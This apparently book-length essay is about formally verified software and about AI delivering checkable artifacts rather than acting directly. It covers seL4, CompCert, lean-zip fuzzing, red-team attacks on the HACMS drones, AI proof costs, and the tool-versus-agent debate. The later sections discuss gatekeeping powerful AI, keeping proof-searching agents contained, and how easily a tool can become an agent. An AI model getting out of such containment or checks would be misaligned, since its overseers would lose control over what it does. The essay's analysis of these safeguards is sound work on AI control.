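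It also matters who starts the experiment. Robin delivers a proposal, and a scientist decides whether to carry it out. In the A-Lab, software picked the next recipe and robots ran it without anyone approving each step. This was direct action, even though its purpose was to check designs. That is reasonable with stable powders in a small furnace. A laboratory that works with viruses could let software choose freely from an approved list of ingredients and conditions, and require a person to approve anything else.

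## Verified parts inside unverified systems

Almost every checked artifact ends up inside a larger system that nobody has fully checked. A docking program gets the spacecraft's position from sensors, through software that other people wrote, and it may share a computer with unrelated programs. The proof protects the spacecraft only if the rest of the system behaves as the proof assumes.

### Assumptions and guarantees

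Engineers can keep track of these dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, they write down what it guarantees and what it assumes about everything around it. Suppose part A delivers a guarantee *G* if its surroundings satisfy an assumption *E*, and part B delivers *E* if some further condition *F* holds. Then A and B together deliver *G* whenever *F* holds:

$$(A:\; E \Rightarrow G) \;\text{ and }\; (B:\; F \Rightarrow E) \;\Longrightarrow\; (A \text{ with } B:\; F \Rightarrow G)$$

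The engineers can check each part separately, but they still have to establish *F*, either by checking another part or by measuring the world.

In the example of the craft in the wind, once a second the verified controller reads the position *x* and commands a shift of −0.5*x*, and the wind adds at most 0.1 metres. The controller is part A, *G* is that the craft stays within one metre of its point, and *E* is that the controller receives the craft's true position. In a real craft, the sensor might send its reading as text, such as "-0.7", which another program, a parser, would turn into a number. Suppose this parser is unverified and ignores minus signs.

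At 0.7, the controller halves the error. At −0.7, it receives 0.7, commands a shift of −0.35 and sends the craft to −1.05, outside the interval. Even from −0.1, each command increases the error by half, and the craft leaves the interval after six seconds in still air. The controller's proof is still correct, but *E* is false. Tests in which the wind always blew towards the positive side would never reveal the fault.

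The engineers could either prove the parser correct or make *E* easier to satisfy. The controller's proof still holds if the reading is wrong by up to 0.8 metres, because half the position, half the reading error and the wind add up to at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1 metre. This tolerance covers a badly calibrated sensor but not the missing minus sign, which turns −0.7 into 0.7, an error of 1.4 metres.

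They could also check each reading as it arrives. A rule that rejects positions more than a metre away would accept 0.7. A better rule turns the number back into text and compares it with the sensor's message, so it would reject 0.7 if the message was "-0.7". The parser can then stay unverified, though the craft needs something safe to do when the check rejects a reading. *F* also remains, because the sensor still has to measure the position correctly.

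Assumptions can be circular. The sensor works only within 1.5 metres of the point, so it relies on the controller to keep the craft close, and the controller relies on the sensor. Assuming that each part works in order to prove the other does may not prove that either works. The circularity is harmless if each reading depends only on earlier commands, each command depends only on readings already taken, and the craft starts within range, because the proof can then proceed one second at a time.

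De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that verified parts should fit together correctly by construction if they share a specification. A commenter in a forum thread about the essay, started by the pseudonymous user regulator, calls this a mistake. The claim is true of everything in the shared specification but fails for whatever the specification leaves out. For example, two verified programs that each need 60 percent of a computer's memory can't run together.

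### lean-zip

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. De Moura told The Peterman Post that the project, which Kim Morrison started, would have seemed impossible six months earlier. One of its main theorems covers any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level ℓ:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

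The theorem alone is a loose specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other proofs cover steps of the compression format, and de Moura reports that the code also passed zlib's own tests. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but phones and web servers have to open files from strangers, some of whom may want to crash them.

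In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reported a test of such files. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to look for failures. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105.8 million runs and found no memory faults in the verified code, but the test found two faults elsewhere.

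One fault was in Lean's runtime, a C++ library that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. The runtime is separate from Lean's kernel, where flaws can let false proofs through. When reserving memory, the runtime added a few bytes to the requested size for its own bookkeeping. If that size was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped round to almost zero. The runtime then reserved far too little space, and the program could write past the end of it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

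The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which had no proofs. An archive records the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A false figure could therefore crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check. The same check in lean-zip would also have stopped archives from triggering the runtime fault, though other Lean programs would still have been exposed to it.

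The fuzzing tools looked for crashes and memory faults, and Lean's language rules already prevent most memory faults in ordinary Lean code. The result is therefore impressive but not mainly evidence about the theorems. Claude credited those rules without knowing that anyone had proved anything about the program.

### Where earlier studies found the faults

Two older studies found a similar pattern in software that people had verified by hand. CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that its proof shows that safety properties of the source code also hold for the machine instructions, so a programmer can verify the source and rely on the compiled program.

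In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. The bugs in CompCert included six cases of wrong output from its unverified front end. One came from comparing −1 with 1 as if both were unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into about 4.3 billion.

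Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the processor. The description didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits of one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong output from the verified middle of the compiler, where every other compiler tested had bugs. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to parts of the front end.

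The second study looked at distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that coordinate the servers.

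Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim treated each network read as a client's whole request, but the operating system may deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. Verdi also separated commands with line breaks but did not mark line breaks inside a client's text, so the server could interpret one command as several.

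Chapar's shim assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. Suppose one user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". Another user reads "Request" and answers "Reply". If the network then delivers the "NA" message again, the server restores "NA", and a third user sees the reply but not the request, which is exactly what Chapar's proof was meant to prevent.

| Study | Faults in the verified part | Faults elsewhere |
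|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | No wrong output found | 6 in the front end, 2 in the description of the processor |
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | None found in the protocols | 11 in or around the shim, 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications |
| To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, lean-zip | No memory faults found | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in the archive reader |

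The division between verified and unverified parts isn't perfectly clean. One of the eleven shim bugs occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. The code ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a failure the proof didn't rule out because it didn't cover memory use. Two of the three faults in verification tools could make a tool approve an incorrect program.

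These faults were in the shims, specifications and helper scripts, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim bugs.

### seL4

The seL4 microkernel may be the most thoroughly verified part of any practical system. An operating system's kernel (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) is the code with unrestricted access to the hardware. A microkernel keeps this code as small as possible and runs everything else, including device drivers, as ordinary programs.

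In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a proof that connects three layers. The top layer specifies what the kernel does for each request from a program. The middle layer specifies how the kernel does it, including every data structure. The bottom layer is the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The researchers proved that each layer does only what the layer above allows, so anything they prove about the kernel's behaviour at the top also holds for the C code.

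The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof makes no assumptions about the programs that run on the kernel. It models them as able to do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C. Proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification then found another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, some of which could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

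Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the kernel's machine instructions match its C code, and proofs that the kernel enforces its access rules. By then the proof had grown to roughly 480,000 lines.

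### The test helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether a few parts like this could protect a whole vehicle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with up to two pilots or none. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the original vehicles and all their source code. They took control of the quadcopter in flight while its operator's computer crashed.

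The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out memory faults. They proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message that reaches it eventually gets through to the motor controller. Nobody can prove that messages will reach it, since an attacker can jam the radio. After another six weeks the attackers hadn't broken in.

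In the next phase the researchers added unverified software to the mission computer, which handles communication and flight plans. The computer ran seL4 with two compartments, one holding the verified code for communicating with the ground and the other holding Linux and a camera application. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling during its flight test.

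The attackers couldn't break into the vehicles from outside. They then received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in, and could run any code there. They could wreck the camera application, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. When they repeated the attack on the quadcopter in the air, the camera application failed completely, but everything needed for flight kept working.

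In the last phase, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor a camera that arrived already infected could make the helicopter leave.

This is strong evidence for the design, although it comes from one group of skilled people with limited time. AI can now search for flaws much faster, so the same six weeks would be a harder test today. The program also assumed that the hardware was correct.

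### Why isolation helps

Without isolation, any program might overwrite another's memory, so a proof about one program would have to assume that all the others behave correctly. If a kernel keeps programs apart, the proof need only make assumptions about the kernel and the few channels it allows. The seL4 project notes that even a complete guest system such as Linux can be isolated this way, communicating only through channels that seL4 enforces.

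Suppose a vehicle runs 20 unverified programs, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If nothing separates the programs, an attacker who takes over any of them can reach the flight controller. If the kernel lets only two of them send the controller messages, the chance that an attacker can reach it falls to about 2 percent, and the controller can still reject messages that make no sense.

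This is why Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying all the code in a system. They would start with the parts that protect other parts, such as kernels, compilers and sandboxes. Backup controllers and their decision modules also rely on isolation.

Isolating a program doesn't make it better at its job. If the quadcopter had needed its camera to find a landing place, the attack would have ended the mission. If engineers let an unverified program steer, the kernel will deliver any bad commands the program sends.

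### Guarding the boundaries

Engineers can write a program so that it compiles only if the code on one side of a boundary meets the other side's assumptions. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean for another format, Zstandard. At one point the program reads the first byte of a block of data, which in C would cause unpredictable behaviour if the block were empty. In Lean, the programmer can prove that the block isn't empty. The function that reads the block returns the data with a proof of its length, so later code can rely on that length.

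The format also depends on a table that the decoder jumps around in. Each row gives a starting number and how many bits to read next, and the decoder adds the value of those bits to the starting number to get the number of the next row. In a table with rows 0 to 15, a starting number of 12 and two bits lead to a row from 12 to 15. If the row gave three bits by mistake, the decoder could jump to row 19, past the end of the table. A fast decoder doesn't check every jump, so it relies on the table being correct. An ImperialViolet post reports that several AI models took about 20 minutes to prove that the table is always right, although they had to rewrite part of the code that builds it.

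Input from outside the program can't carry a proof, so a program has to check it on arrival, as the quadcopter does with its messages. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend testing the shim without the verified code behind it. Their tools deliver network packets twice or out of order, interrupt disk writes and make the operating system report errors. These tests, together with a few checks on the verification tools and specifications, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

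A verified compiler removes the assumption that the compiler is correct, but it may produce slower code. Code compiled with CompCert ran 12 percent slower than code compiled with GCC, the standard compiler, at a common optimization setting. ImperialViolet's decompressor, which used Lean's ordinary compiler, was ten times slower than the usual tool. Its author tried to replace slow functions with fast assembly code and have AI prove that each replacement always agreed with the original. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor the AI models could get it to work for larger ones.

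Proofs usually stop at the hardware. The seL4 researchers assumed as little as they could about how devices behave, so their proof has to work for almost anything a device might do. But a processor can also fail to enforce rules that everyone takes for granted. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let programs infer the contents of memory they had no permission to read. A kernel proof that assumes the processor enforces those permissions can't protect against these flaws.

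### Production systems in 2026

AI is now helping to verify or specify parts of software already in use. According to a June talk by Lean's developers, a Microsoft team verifies the cryptography library SymCrypt as its engineers wrote it, and the proofs must be updated when the engineers rewrite code for new processors. The talk also describes a Google project for Rust code that bypasses the language's safety checks, which causes about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. The project's developers, including AI agents, write the conditions for using each piece of code next to it. If they can't inspect an operation, they state what it requires and what it provides as an explicit assumption, which a reviewer can find and question.

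Specifications can be useful even without proofs. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026) used an agent based on OpenAI's Codex to write executable C specifications for pKVM, the Android hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart on one device. Tests can then compare what the hypervisor did with what it should have done.

The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some broke the rules on which program owns which page of memory, and some could have leaked a virtual machine's memory or corrupted the hypervisor's own. These bugs would have undermined every program that relied on the hypervisor for isolation. Every bug the agent classed as serious was real, and the work took less than a month of human time. However, the specifications catch only bugs that some test triggers, so others may remain.

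Two parts of a system can also stop matching after someone has proved that their designs fit together. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, has described a case. One part of Monad's software accepts transactions and another executes them slightly later. The accepting part uses account balances that are three blocks old, so it needs some assurance that a customer can still pay the fee. The executing part provides this by rejecting, with some exceptions, any spending that would take an account below 10 units of the currency. If Alice had 50 units three blocks ago and tries to send 48, it rejects the transfer, so she can still pay a fee of 4.

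In July 2025 the company proved that this design always leaves enough for the fee, but the code still had a bug. To run transactions in parallel, the executing part predicts balances and checks the predictions afterwards. While one programmer was writing the 10-unit rule, another changed how that check worked, and the new code didn't record what it had assumed about a balance. The bug wasn't visible in either programmer's code alone. On a test network, one server crashed when a transaction couldn't pay.

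In June 2026, Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document several times, and it never found the bug. It found the bug when given a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample. The company has noticed that agents may spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one, so it makes sense to ask for counterexamples before a proof.

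Category Labs has since proved that the function applying the 10-unit rule matches the design. The proof assumes seven properties of the rest of the code that executes transactions, mostly about how a transaction can change balances. The part that accepts transactions was still unverified in June. If it accepted a transaction that couldn't be paid for, the verified function wouldn't help, and the whole blockchain could stop.

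## Which work can be recast, and at what cost

Software, controllers, tax rules and drug candidates all fit the pattern to some degree, and other kinds of work might too. Five questions help to decide whether a task fits:

1. Can someone state the goal precisely enough to tell a good result from a bad one?
2. Is there a check that costs less than the mistakes it would catch?
3. Is there time to run the check before anyone needs the result?
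4. Is the setting stable, or does somebody have a good model of it?
5. Can people use the product without the AI being there?

If the answer to one of these questions is no, people can sometimes change the task to make it yes, usually by preparing a plan or program in advance and checking that.

### Eight kinds of work

Cryptographic code meets nearly every condition for this pattern. Published standards define what an encryption routine must compute, a proof assistant can check the code before release, and running it doesn't require an AI. The weak point is the environment in which the code runs, because a proof about the code's output doesn't stop an attacker from learning a key by timing it. Amazon already uses verified code for a related purpose, adding random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal individuals' data. According to slides from Lean's developers, more than 12,000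 lines of proof support this code, and it produces one kind of noise more than twice as fast as a standard alternative.

Grid scheduling means deciding which power stations will run in each hour of the next day. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. Station A can supply up to 80 at £20 per megawatt-hour, B up to 60 at £30, and C up to 50 at £50. A and B could meet the demand for £2,200 an hour, but B couldn't cover it alone if A broke down, so all three have to run. If each running station must produce at least 10 megawatts, the cheapest safe plan is 80 from A and 10 each from B and C, for £2,400 an hour. To check that the plan is safe, a program removes each station in turn and tests whether the other two could still supply 100 megawatts. Engineers understand grids well and have hours to check a plan. But forecasts of demand and wind can be wrong, and somebody has to decide how much risk of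 a blackout is acceptable.

Tax calculation also fits the pattern well, because the arithmetic is exact and the law usually changes on known dates. People still have to settle whatever the statute leaves open and check the program against it.

In drug design, the product is a molecule, which works the same way whoever designed it. Checking it requires a trial with patients, which can take years, and nobody has a model of the human body good enough to replace the trial.

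A translated contract is a finished product, and there is usually time for a bilingual lawyer to read it. No formula defines a good translation, so a machine can check only parts of the text, such as whether "30 days" has become "13 days". When a live conversation is translated, there is no time for a lawyer to review the translation.

During an emergency, the right action depends on what happened a minute ago, so there is little to check in advance. But planners do much of the work beforehand. They can ask an AI for a plan that puts an ambulance within eight minutes of every address, and a program can check the plan against measured travel times.

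A seller might tell the AI not to accept less than £200,000 for a house. A program can check that a draft contract respects this limit. But a contract for £205,000 would pass the check even if the buyer would have paid £240,000, and nobody can prove what a particular buyer would have paid.

Psychotherapy meets almost none of the conditions for recasting work as a verifiable artifact. Clients often discover what they want during treatment, the effects take months to appear, and each reply affects the client as soon as they hear it. The conversation is the treatment, so there is no separate artifact to deliver. Researchers could test a self-help workbook in a trial, but that is a different service from therapy.

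| Work | Goal stated? | Affordable check? | Time to check? | Stable or well-modelled setting? | Usable without the AI? | What an AI could hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | The code and its proof |
| Grid scheduling | Mostly | Yes | Yes, a day ahead | Mostly | Yes | A schedule, or a program that makes schedules |
| Tax calculation | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Until the law changes | Yes | A program set beside the statute |
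| Drug design | Partly | Slow and expensive | Usually | No | Yes | A molecule and a test it must pass |
| Translation | No | By people | For documents | Yes | For documents | A written text |
| Emergency response | Partly | For plans | For plans | No | For plans | Ambulance positions and procedures |
| Negotiation | Partly | For fixed limits | Sometimes | No | Only the contract | A draft agreement |
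| Psychotherapy | No | Slow | No | No | No | A workbook |

### Products that people have to judge

A machine can check a grid schedule, but people have to judge a translation. People also judge the results in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark that gives AI agents freelance projects clients have paid for. They decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's.

Clients who receive such a product are still better off than if the AI had acted directly, because they can see the work and refuse it before using it. But a reviewer has to spend time on every attempt. If an AI fails 39 times before it succeeds, a proof checker can quickly reject the failures, while a human reviewer would have to look at all 40 attempts. People also miss flaws that aren't visible in the work itself, such as a logo's close resemblance to one they have never seen.

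Many products need both automated checks and human judgment. A program can test whether every link on a website works and every page loads within two seconds, and the client can then judge whether the site looks good.

### How advocates and critics draw the line

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. It excludes chatbots, as well as problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences between people average out.

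Electricity demand is easier to predict for many households together than for one. Suppose each of a million households has a 10 percent chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. If they decide independently, total demand will be close to 200 megawatts, typically varying by only 0.6 megawatts. The total is less predictable when they are all watching the same football match. A negotiator or therapist deals with one person, so that person's unpredictability doesn't average out.

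Dickson is more sceptical. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that about half of Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. Perfectly verified code would leave the other 80 percent. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann's answer is to combine proofs with cryptographic authentication and trusted hardware, which would also take a lot of work to build.

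Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile in power plants and water treatment, and verification to help make self-driving cars safer. But Dickson doesn't expect guarantees that drones will never hurt anyone, that chatbots will never misinform, or that DNA-making machines can't make anything harmful.

For the DNA machines, part of this disagreement is about what to specify. Omohundro explains in a comment on Ammann's post that the proposal was that a biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe and the machine would refuse all others. Engineers can specify and check that refusal. The board would still have to examine the biology of each new sequence before anyone could make it.

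Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal methods but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a safety specification only move the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software wherever it works better than a neural network, but expects that much work will still need a neural network, with all its risks.

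One commenter on Ammann's post complains that advocates limit the method to well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, then appeal to the dangers of general AI when arguing that it matters. The criticism is fair when someone makes both claims about the same system. Ammann argues more narrowly that verified infrastructure would make it harder for people or AI systems to cause a disaster, a benefit that doesn't require verifying the general AI.

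Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) provides a related estimate, based on two language models' ratings of 18,796 descriptions of work tasks. It estimates that people could delegate 35.2 percent of the world's working time to AI agents at least partly, but only 2.5 percent completely. These estimates don't account for whether anyone could check the result, so the commenter's question remains open.

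### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has had to decide where to try the approach first. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper that checks its output.

ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI in November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple already thought the programme would probably reject every applicant. The programme later moved the £18 million it had set aside for specialised AI into tools for producing verified artifacts.

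It also cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to Ammann's programme page, this was partly because the original plan assumed companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. A verified docking or grid program offers little protection against a general model that anyone can already use for something else.

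The updated thesis of May 2026 says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". Ammann therefore wants the programme to help society withstand AI-enabled attacks. One early candidate was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, many of which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Software also gives faster feedback than physical systems, which matters because the programme ends in 2027.

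The programme changed direction before testing the method on grids at a large scale, so this doesn't show that the method fails there. The thesis still lists grids and supply chains among its 39 possible applications, but not translation, negotiation or therapy. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains.

### What a proof costs now

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, compares the cost of a proof with the expected cost of the bugs it would prevent. Suppose a 1,000-line program has a 5 percent chance each year of a bug that costs $1 million, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Kleppmann estimates that verifying the seL4 kernel took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate and $1,000 a day, verifying this program would cost $500,000 and take ten years to pay for itself, even if the proof prevented every such bug.

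AI has greatly reduced this cost. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including the time to build a new verification framework. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, that is about 0.03 person-days per line. At that rate, verifying the 1,000-line program would cost about $31,000, which would be recovered in under eight months.

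The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including cloud computers. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts in this kind of work, and they typed 6,058 prompts. Most were short instructions to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they mainly chose which abstractions to use.

Keeping the proof up to date also took little work. The researchers moved to a new version of the xv6 code 26 times, and a typical update took 35 minutes of the AI's time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the new code added a check and the specification had to change too. For seL4, one difficult change to the kernel took about one person-year.

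The world model needed more human attention. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model of the computer with an emulator and two processors, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model assumed that the disk handled requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them. They had to change the model and then the proofs that relied on it.

Small programs now cost very little to verify once someone has written the specification. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 competition programs for $1,792. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first and Opus took over only the theorems it failed to prove, which cut the recorded cost to $643.

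The researchers work for the company that makes the verifier, but Lean's kernel checked the proofs, so this conflict of interest matters less than it would if the results rested on their judgment. The specifications need more care, because experts reviewed the originals but the team then translated them for its own tool. Tests confirmed 658 translations. An AI agent reviewed most of the others, but in two groups it reviewed only a sample, which left 138 translations with neither a test nor a review.

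Costs rise when theorems depend on one another, as they do in whole repositories. According to figures from Ye and colleagues, some of them estimates, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.53 per proved specification at its default setting and $1.21 at its highest. At the highest setting it proved 603 more specifications for an extra $1,937, or about $3.20 each, six times the default average. Unfinished runs also cost more than successful ones, because the agents kept working on theorems they couldn't prove.

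Recasting work this way still takes people's time. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI turned two written proofs into about 2,000 lines of machine-checked proof each, for about $140 apiece. Human reviewers mainly checked whether the theorems and definitions matched the papers. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a library of formalized economics research, reports that people have done little of this checking so far and that AI judges are doing it in their place.

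### Do agents outcompete tools?

Low prices won't help this design pattern if customers prefer an AI that just does the job. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful in 2012. In a critique reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he expected very capable AI to work like Google Maps by default, as a tool that calculates and explains but doesn't carry out the result. Google Maps works out routes and displays the best ones, and the user decides whether to follow them.

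Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want to reach their destination rather than get good directions. An AI that acts is worth more to them, and requiring a human to approve each step slows it down. If human approval takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed.

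This is a strong argument against approving actions one by one, but a much weaker one against approving a program once. Suppose a person needs one minute to approve an action and 16 hours to review the specification of a program that performs such actions. The program saves time after 960 actions. If it performs a million, the review takes less than a tenth of a second per action. For a single flight booking, though, the specification would take far longer than the booking, so an agent would be much the better choice.

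Gwern also argues that agency makes an AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. Verified work already uses this advantage. During the xv6 project, Claude's agents made about 500,000 tool calls while searching for proofs, then handed over a proof for Rocq to check. This is safe only if the agents stay inside their workspace, so the approach depends on containment as well as checking.

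Hatfield-Dodds raises the related problem that someone can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. A company can keep its general model private and supply only finished products, but a competitor may release its own.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI systems that provide services, with agents as just one product they can make. He accepts that speed will favour AI control in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He applies the same reasoning to medical research, where different systems could design experiments, analyse results and compare proposals, while regulators and physicians keep their present roles.

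The AI services Drexler describes often don't come with a machine-checkable guarantee. He uses translation to argue, correctly, that an AI can do a task well without a formal specification, but people then have to judge the product. The argument also works best when decision-makers have time to think and competitors don't force them to hurry.

Data on current use partly support both sides. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77 percent of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface followed an automation pattern, compared with about half on its chat site. That fits Gwern's prediction, but people can automate making a product as well as taking an action. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study in which programming accounted for 58 percent of the text that models processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. People can check programs before using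 them, though these figures don't show how often they do.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States, and many of their answers favoured letting AI do large parts of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People with this preference may still choose a cheaper or faster product that gives them less control. ARIA's programme no longer expects an international agreement to require checks soon. Unless governments require them, most companies will probably pay for checks only when a mistake would cost the company itself more. A firm whose faulty program mainly harms other people has much less reason to pay, even at a dollar a proof.
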